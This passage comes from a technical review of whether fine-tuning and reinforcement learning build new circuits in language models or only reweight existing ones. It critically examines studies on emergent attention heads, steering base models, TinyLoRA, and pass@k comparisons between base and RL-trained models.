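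Another test by Ou and colleagues has a similar weakness. They took the sets of edges found at four points in GPT-2 Small's training and ran each set at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the edges chosen after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those chosen before it. If training had only strengthened the original pathway, the early edges should have performed about as well. But the early edges came from a model that could not recall most of the answers, so the search had little recall to trace, and their poor performance later is unsurprising. Recall through even these edges began to improve in the optimisation phase, which suggests that much of the improvement happened inside components both sets shared.

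The results also seem to conflict with those of Zucchet and colleagues, whose model learned about new people with hardly any change to its attention patterns. That model had already read many biographies of the same kind, while GPT-2 had read general web text. The formation phase may therefore be when a model adapts its recall to an unfamiliar kind of text. Jang and colleagues' finding that training on one set of capitals made another set retrievable also supports this interpretation.

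### When circuits change and little is learned

A circuit can change a lot without the model learning much. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models on 9,171 Wikipedia articles that had been updated since the models were pretrained. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, more than half of the original circuit's edges were gone after one epoch. Recall rose unevenly, peaking at 50% for frequently mentioned people and places, up from 38%, and at 33% for rare ones, up from 22%. When the researchers extended training to 100 epochs on the 100 most relevant articles, recall peaked between epochs 3 and 5, then collapsed.

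*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined copies of OLMo-2-1B saved throughout its pretraining, including the "anneals", a last stage that probably used more text resembling test questions. Accuracy on addition jumped from 2% to 37% in that stage, while the circuit for indirect object identification became much less important. A score for how much worse the model performs without that circuit was 50–70% through most of training and 9–13% after the anneals. Training may have built another mechanism for the task, or it may have strengthened backup heads that could already perform it, as happened with GPT-2 in the experiments of Chhabra and colleagues.

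### Is the length of training what matters?

If long training builds new mechanisms and short training only adjusts existing ones, the reweighting view could still hold for short training. The number of passes through the data seems at first to support this.

| Study | Starting weights | Training data | Epochs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanda and colleagues | Random | About 3,800 sums | About 10,000 | Circuit for addition |
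| Wang, Yue and colleagues | Random | About 310,000 facts and combinations | About 1,100 | Two-step circuit |
| Ou and colleagues | Pretrained | 133,408 biographies | 7–25 | Edges settle after epochs 1–7 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Pretrained | 100 articles | 100 | Recall peaks early, then collapses |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Pretrained | Indirect object sentences | 100 | Old circuit grows stronger |

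The epoch count for the two-step circuit is an estimate from the number of steps and the batch size.

Training length is a poor explanation, though, because the long delay mostly reflects what the training data contain. When Wang, Yue and colleagues supplied 18 combinations per single fact instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the data set at a fixed ratio did not change the delay relative to the time needed to fit the data. A model that memorises has to store one more answer for each extra combination, while the two-step circuit never needs more than two copies of each single fact. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic-like tasks, so a network can build a general mechanism without a long plateau.

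Long training doesn't reliably build a new circuit either. Training GPT-2 on indirect objects for a hundred epochs strengthened a circuit it already had, and training Llama on Wikipedia articles for a hundred epochs damaged its recall. In both cases, the training data put little pressure on the model to develop a new procedure.

The starting weights probably matter more. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that pretrained models do addition with periodic features like those in the modular-addition circuit. A model fine-tuned on sums can build on these features, whereas the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had to learn its own from scratch.

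Even pretraining builds some abilities late. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde et al., 2026) tracked five grammatical patterns through pretraining and found that the model generalised each to new phrases only after a delay. Continued pretraining uses the same objective and the same kind of weight updates, so there is no natural point at which a model should stop being able to form circuits. The reweighting view is easier to defend as a claim about tasks that the model's existing parts can nearly do, however long training lasts. A proper test would take a pretrained model with no working circuit for a task, train it on data that make a general procedure more efficient than memorising, and trace the circuit at every stage. Studies of small transformers have done this, but studies of pretrained models have so far done only parts of it.

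## Do reasoning models gain attention heads that their base models did not use?

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Developers usually train such models by distillation, RLVR or both. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits in several of these models with those in their base models, and reported that training produces new, specialised attention heads. The circuits differ, but the tests of what the new heads do are weak, and one test suggests that the base model was already using these heads.

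### Circuits before and after reasoning training

The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 336 attention heads. Park and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained on answers from its large reasoning model R1. They also trained the base model with SFT on R1's answers to mathematics problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, and with GRPO on the same problems or on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Every 100 steps they saved a checkpoint and searched it for a circuit with EAP-IG, the edge-scoring method from the arithmetic study. They ran the search on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year.

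The base model's circuit contained 56 heads. An emergent head is one in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

| Training | Emergent heads | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation by DeepSeek | 32 | Mostly in early to middle layers |
| SFT on R1's answers | 34 | Mostly in middle to late layers, and most persist |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | Heads appear and vanish during training |
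| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Heads appear and vanish during training |

After distillation, about two thirds of the old heads and all the old MLP layers remained in the circuit, so the new heads mostly added to the old ones instead of replacing them. Under SFT, about half of the emergent heads appeared in the first 100 steps. Under GRPO, the number of emergent heads rose and fell with the reward. A later test used the emergent heads from step 2,500 of GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k, and there was apparently only one.

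Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly re-optimises knowledge and pathways the model already has, as the reweighting view holds. Their argument for new structure therefore depends on their SFT and distillation results.

The contrast is less clear in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO brought in many more heads after step 500, in a pattern closer to SFT. The researchers suggest that this model needed broader changes because it was weaker at mathematics, though they call the link a correlation. As in the arithmetic study, heads near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit could also enter or leave it without changing much.

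### What happens without the new heads

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of five to ten of them to zero and retested the model. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives percent correct for the two distilled models. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

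| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
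| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a loss of one problem out of thirty. It raised the 7B model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems. Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of thirty, as it would be if the model had answered each problem once. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each of thirty problems, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.8 problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the noise somewhat smaller, but neither change is much evidence of a real effect.

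Averaging over the four tests reduces the noise a little. On average, the 1.5B model lost 5.5 points without the emergent heads and 5.8 points without the base model's heads, so the new heads were no more important than the old ones. In the 7B model, removing any of the three groups raised the average by 3 or 4 points. Park and colleagues did not remove random sets of heads, which would have shown how much damage to expect from losing any five to ten heads.

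Setting a head's output to zero is also a harsh test, because later layers may rely on a part of that output that hardly varies from one problem to the next. Replacing the output with its average is gentler. In the distilled 1.5B model, doing this to five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did doing it to five of the base model's heads. The researchers preferred zeroing partly because averaging barely separated the two groups of heads, and they treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

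Another ablation counts against the claim more directly. When Park and colleagues removed heads that had emerged under SFT, scores fell from 13.3% to zero on AIME 2024, from 38.5% to 0.05% on AMC and from 56.0% to 0.1% on MATH. The starting scores match Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before further training, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from the base model. If so, the base model could hardly solve any of these problems without heads that were missing from its circuit.

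This is possible because EAP-IG measures differences between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that does the same essential work on both scores close to zero. The base model may therefore have already used an "emergent" head, even though the head was absent from its circuit.

Scaling the output of heads in the base model gave similarly puzzling results. Halving the output of heads that had emerged under GRPO on GSM8K raised the MATH score from 56.0% to 63.0% and lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. Multiplying their output by 1.3 also raised the MATH score, to 60.2%, and lowered the AIME score to 3.3%. If these heads were responsible for a particular reasoning skill, we would not expect opposite changes to have such similar effects.

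### How the prompt changes the circuit

The base and trained circuits were also found using different text. The base model's clean prompt included the start of an answer in that model's own style, such as "We'll use Python to help us solve", and its corrupted prompt had an answer in the reasoning model's style. Park and colleagues swapped the two styles for the reasoning model, so its clean prompt had an opening such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

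In the arithmetic study, the clean and corrupted problems had different answers, so the circuit showed how the model got from the numbers to the result. Here the contrast is between two styles of writing, so the circuits may mostly show how each model continues text in its own style, which isn't necessarily how it solves the problem.

Two other results from *Thinking Sparks!* show that changing the input text alone can change a circuit. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B one of its own answers without the marker that normally opens its reasoning, and the circuit became much more complex. Qwen3-8B has a prompt-template setting that turns off written reasoning, and using it brought many more heads into the circuit. The weights were identical, so by the same standard these heads "emerged" without any training.

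Head 8 of the first layer is a likely example. It entered the circuit under SFT and both GRPO runs. A first-layer head reads the prompt's tokens before any other layer has processed them, so a change in wording is an obvious reason for its signal to change.

A better comparison would run both styles of text through both models. If a head appeared in both models on reasoning-style text, its appearance would be due to the text. A head that appeared in the trained model on both styles, but never in the base model, would be much better evidence that training caused the change.

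### Steering a base model into reasoning

If distillation installs new mechanisms and reinforcement learning mostly uses old ones, it should be easier to make a base model imitate an RL-trained model than to make it imitate a distilled one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025).

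They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes internal activity using a few categories at a time, to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's working. This gave 5 to 15 categories per model, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they trained a steering vector, which is added to the base model's internal activity to push the model towards that kind of step.

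The base model then wrote an answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models favoured different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to identify the category and added the matching vector to the base model. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed. The table shows some of their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Models whose names begin with ORZ come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project.

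| Reasoning model | Training | Base score | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

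Across three sets of problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for the four RL-trained models and 11% for the four distilled ones. For the RL-trained models, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, and the learned vectors in randomly chosen categories closed only 20–28% of the gap. The base model must therefore contain mechanisms that respond usefully to these particular directions.

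Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The claim about RL needs a qualification, because the timing in the experiment came from the trained reasoning model. Training could have built whatever determines when that model checks a result. Steering also left about half of the gap open for the 7B model on the two sets of MATH problems, and 40–50% for the 32B model.

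The second half is harder to interpret because it rests on a failure. Distillation may have built mechanisms that no steering vector can produce in the base model, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding vectors may have worked less well. Distilled models also imitate R1's wording, so the vectors may have had more style to reproduce.

Venhoff and colleagues compare R1-Distill-1.5B with plain Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whereas *Thinking Sparks!* lists the instruction-tuned version as the baseline in its setup. If Park and colleagues used that version, some of the heads they call emergent may have been in the plain model's circuit and dropped out of it during instruction tuning.

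In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained a single steering vector at one layer of a model and, for many choices of layer, recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. This avoids the problem of borrowed timing, because a fixed vector cannot control when each step happens, so the model's existing machinery must do so.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a more specific change in backtracking, where a model abandons a line of working and tries another. The study took a direction associated with backtracking from the base model's activity. Adding this direction to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as effectively as adding one taken from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction caused backtracking in the base model.

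The base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. Similarly, in the two-step arithmetic problems, the separate steps were partly in place but not connected. A connection that starts to perform a new function counts here as new structure, unless the base model already had that connection but too weakly to affect its output.

### How few numbers can training change?

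Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited the room that training had to build anything. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and the researchers usually kept only two directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many matrices can share these numbers, so there can be as few as one to train.

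The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems. The table gives its average score over six sets of problems and results for Qwen2.5-7B-Math.

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training only 13 numbers gave the first model about two thirds of the gain from full training. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to describe a new procedure for solving mathematics problems. So nearly everything that produced this part of the gain must already have been in the model or in the fixed matrices built from its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

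Their best-known result, 91% on GSM8K after training 13 parameters, is less informative. They give the model's score before this training as 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table, so the gain could be 15 points or only about 3.

The experiment shows that a very small change can be enough to improve a model, but full training may improve it in another way. The result also depends heavily on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Math, changing 196 numbers produced only 29% of the full gain, and changing 100,352 still produced only 80%. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the researchers note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were on mathematics.

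SFT did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues attribute this to SFT training the model to reproduce every word of the supplied answers, including details that don't help solve the problem. In GRPO, right-or-wrong rewards for four answers provide at most four bits of information. SFT may therefore need much of its extra capacity for wording rather than for building new mechanisms.

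### Why SFT changes more weights than GRPO

Without such limits, SFT also changes more of the weights than reinforcement learning does. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for SFT. In two experiments, they restarted from the original model, trained only the weights that reinforcement learning had changed, and got nearly the same final model.

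These results would still leave ample room for a new circuit, even though they seem to support the reweighting view, because a small share of a large model is still a lot of weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a pretrained model, has 671 billion weights. Training left 86% of them unchanged, so about 94 billion changed. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, the changes were spread over almost every layer. In each of the four models whose updates they checked for rank, the update matrices had on average over 99% of the maximum possible rank, which means that training changed the weight matrices in almost as many independent directions as possible.

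"Unchanged" also means that a weight moved by no more than 0.00001 in a 16-bit format. For weights near 0.02, that format stores values about 0.00012 apart, so rounding may hide many small changes.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same school-level mathematics problems with GRPO, which used the model's own answers, and with SFT, which used R1's. GRPO raised the model's MATH-500 score from 35% to 40% and lowered its GSM8K score from 80% to 78%. From the same starting scores, three passes of SFT raised MATH-500 to 42% and lowered GSM8K to 56%. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens each attention head attends to. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO may direct heads to different tokens while leaving the information they pass on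 much the same.

Their title describes GRPO as amplifying existing abilities and SFT as replacing them, but the evidence for this is preliminary. SFT changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO did, and its learning rate was 50 times higher. The researchers warn about this difference, which they could not remove because GRPO became unstable at higher rates. The model had also been through RLVR before the experiment, which could easily have missed changes that occur when a model first learns to reason this way.

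Park and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for their main GRPO run, so the same problem affects their contrast between lasting and temporary heads. The difference in learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since GRPO brought many heads into the Llama circuit at an even lower learning rate.

Who wrote the training answers may matter more than whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT, like reinforcement learning, changed few weights when the model trained on correct answers it had sampled itself. They attribute the sparse updates mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. The SFT models in *Thinking Sparks!* and *Scalpel vs. Hammer* were trained on R1's answers, as were the distilled models that Venhoff and colleagues could not reproduce by steering. Tracing the circuits of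 a model after SFT on its own correct answers would show whether the persistent heads come from the training method or from R1's text.

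## Does reinforcement learning stay within what the base model can already sample?

Because RLVR trains a model only on answers it has sampled itself, one might expect it to make existing solutions more frequent without helping the model solve new problems. Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 on a wide range of published models. The RL-trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead when given hundreds of tries. These results started a dispute that is still going on.

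In most later counts, when many samples are drawn, the problems that only the base model solves outnumber those that only the RL-trained model solves. But the RL-trained model does solve some new problems, and a model can stop solving a problem while keeping all the mechanisms it used to solve it.

### How the comparison worked

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues studied "zero RL", which applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, so that the two models in each pair differ only by the reinforcement learning. Most of the pairs came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which had used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on school and competition problems. The study also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had high scores on AIME 2024. For programming and for mathematics with images, the starting models had already had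 instruction training or distillation, because open projects had found zero RL unstable in those areas.

Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer in most tests. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together cover 95% of the probability.

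These settings affect which solutions a model can sample. Like the low temperature in SliCK, a temperature of 0.6 makes unlikely tokens even less likely, and the top-p rule can exclude them entirely. If a solution needs a token with a probability of 2% and another token has 98%, the model would never produce that solution under these settings, although its raw probabilities allow it. Yue and colleagues chose 0.6 because the base model became less coherent at temperatures above 1.

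### Why the curves cross

Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but as k grew, the base models' pass@k rose faster and overtook theirs. The other mathematics pairs showed the same pattern, and the base model usually caught up after tens to hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 technical problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found similar curves for visual mathematics and for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

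They also tested Magistral Medium, which was closer to the frontier of the time. Mistral had trained it from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone, without distilling from an existing reasoning model. With one sample per problem, it solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems and eight more AIME 2025 problems than its starting model. Its lead shrank steadily as the number of samples increased.

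*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains mathematically why such curves can cross. At large k, average pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.02%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to about 48%. But the base model was already almost certain to solve the first problem in 256 tries, so the gain adds almost nothing to pass@256. On the second problem, pass@256 falls from 99% to 5%, which lowers the average from nearly 100% to about 52%.

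### What longer training did

Yue and colleagues tracked the change by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and keeping 821 others for testing. The table gives percentages.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
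| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, but pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, which means about 43 fewer problems were solved within 256 attempts. Coverage fell even on the training problems.

However, most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems came before most of the loss in pass@256. By step 150, pass@1 on these problems had risen by 14.9 points, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4. Each step used 256 problems, so by the end the model had practised each training problem about 58 times. Much of the later fall in pass@256 may therefore come from overfitting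 to a small set of problems, which a larger training set might reduce.

Yue and colleagues make the general claim that base models overtake trained ones on all the benchmarks, but some of their figures are closer to a tie. On MATH-500 at k = 256, the GRPO model scored 97.2% after 150 steps, and its base model scored 96.2%.

They also compared GRPO with PPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six algorithms matched the base model's pass@256 of 69.1% or very slightly exceeded it. The researchers measured the remaining room for improvement as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, and it stayed above 40 points for every algorithm. On this measure, no algorithm came close to training the model to reliably solve every problem the base model could occasionally solve.

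### Which problems each model solved

Average scores can hide which problems each model solves. With 1,024 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On MATH-500, with 128 samples per problem, the trained model solved about 5 problems that the base model missed, but missed about 18 that the base model solved.

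For programming, Yue and colleagues report results for one slice of LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, of which 19 were the same. So the trained model missed four problems that the starting model solved, and solved one, number 430, that the starting model did not. The researchers' phrase for their mathematics results, "nearly a subset", also fits here, but problem 430 counts against the claim that RLVR can never add a problem.

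In mathematics, a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and it has many chances to do so when k is large. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and produced at least one sound solution for 23.

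For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked guessable because Qwen2.5-7B sometimes got them right without any working, which left 18. Seven of these were hard for the base model. One of the seven was ambiguous, and the base model had sound working for five of the other six. Six were hard for the trained model, which had sound working for four of them. The base model was evidently doing more than guessing, but the sample is small.

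One of the correct base-model answers that they print shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model has solved a problem. The question asks how many residents of a town own all four items on a list, and the answer is 73. Qwen2.5-7B writes a valid equation, but gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it still arrives at 73. Because the method is right but the arithmetic is wrong, whether this counts as solving the problem depends on what one is trying to measure.

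### The perplexity test

Solving the same problems does not prove that two models solve them in the same way. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to its base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t given the problem and the earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty per token was equal to that of a fair coin toss.

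The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower end of its perplexity on its own answers. Its perplexity on the trained model's answers also fell as training went on. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution and that training sharpened that distribution.

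This is good evidence that the trained model writes in a way typical of its base model, but it cannot show that the base model would find every solution. Perplexity averages over the whole answer, so one decisive but unlikely step may barely change it. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives one of them, the start of the key idea, a probability of one in a million. That token raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write it.

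The choice of problems also limits the test. The important cases are problems that only the trained model can solve. AIME 2024 had none for this pair of models, so the test could not have detected a new line of reasoning on a newly solved problem there.

### Distillation and the limits of the claim

The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on R1's answers, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, but Oat-Zero, trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, did not. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation brings in reasoning patterns from the teacher. The circuit and steering studies did not settle whether the student also builds new mechanisms to use those patterns.

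Yue and colleagues confine their conclusion to current methods, and in their NeurIPS talk they limited it to current RLVR "in the open-source community". They suggest that a model has to rely on what pretraining makes probable, because there are too many possible texts to explore without direction, and answers far from the probable ones are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might change this. They also leave open whether the pattern would hold if developers spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. They could not run DeepSeek-R1-Zero fast enough to test it.

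### Counting gains and losses

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *The Invisible Leash*. Any model could in principle produce any text, so they count the questions for which a model gives at least one verified answer in a stated number of samples. They call this set of questions the model's *empirical support*.

Comparing the base and trained models sorts the questions into four groups. Preservation (P) contains the questions that both models solve. Expansion (E) contains those that only the trained model solves, and shrinkage (S) those that only the base model solves. The rest are out of support. Three ratios then describe the change:

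retention = P / (P + S)

discovery = E / (P + E)

net change = (E − S) / (P + E + S)

The researchers sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on the other sets, which covered science, programming, logic and obscure facts. They sampled 256 per question for OLMo.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained (expansion) | Only base (shrinkage) | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
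| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model gained some questions but lost more. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had an unusually long training run, retention was 93%, discovery was 2.0% and net change was −4.9%. Of its 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

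Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5B distilled model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. On OlympiadBench, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, and losses rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025, coverage at 256 samples rose from 70.0% to 73.3% in mid-training, then fell to 66.7% by the end. A researcher could therefore find expansion or shrinkage in the same run, depending on when training stopped.

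Comparing SFT with DAPO is fairer than comparing the model distilled from R1 with Oat-Zero, because the SFT and DAPO models both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same problems. The table shows results on the three largest benchmarks, with 256 samples per question.

| Benchmark | SFT gained | SFT lost | DAPO gained | DAPO lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
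| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

DAPO scored higher than SFT on Minerva with one try (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT solved more problems over multiple tries, which supports the contrast Yue and colleagues drew. DAPO still solved 43 questions that the base model had missed, and SFT missed 45 that the base model had solved, so neither method only adds or only removes solvable questions.

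### Puzzles where the trained model went further

The counts above leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that formed part of ProRL's training data. Wu and colleagues report results on these puzzles separately, including some of the clearest examples of expansion. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
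| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Boxnet (planning moves of boxes) | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Power functions | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

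The base model solved none of the dice puzzles with four samples per puzzle and all of them with 8,192. On graphs with 20 vertices, its success rate rose from zero to 90.1% and was still rising when sampling stopped. ProRL's advantage on boxnet is harder to dismiss, because it remained at 16,384 samples and the curves for the two models rose in parallel.

Wu and colleagues suggest two causes for such gains. A puzzle may need several steps that the base model can do separately but rarely gets right together, as in the ten-step example at the start of this report. Or the base model may give useful answers in a form that the checker rejects. They found many such answers and changed the prompts and the answer-reading rules so that the checker would accept them, and the remaining gains are those that persisted after this correction. Either cause would let a model solve more puzzles under the checker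 without giving it a new mechanism.

### Losing answers without losing mechanisms

Shrinkage can occur even when training destroys no ability. Suppose a model can use two methods, A and B, and picks one at the start of each answer. A solves 70 of 100 problems, and B solves the other 30. The base model picks each method half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Training rewards A more often, and the model ends up picking A 99.99% of the time. Its pass@1 rises to 70%, while its pass@256 falls to about 71%. Every component that carries out B is still intact, and prompting the model to use B could still work.

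The same arithmetic can hide a new ability. If training had also taught the model a method that solved five problems beyond the original hundred, the fall of 29 would still outweigh the gain of five. A falling pass@k curve therefore does not rule out new mechanisms, although it gives no evidence for them.

This kind of narrowing does occur. When Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question on five mathematics sets, ProRL was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for its base model. The entropy of the final answers, which measures how widely they were spread, was 1.30 for the base model and 0.66 for ProRL. These values correspond to choosing among roughly 3.7 and 1.9 equally likely answers. On the power-function puzzles, ProRL scored 90.1% with both 8 and 1,024 samples, which suggests that it very consistently answered the remaining puzzles wrong.

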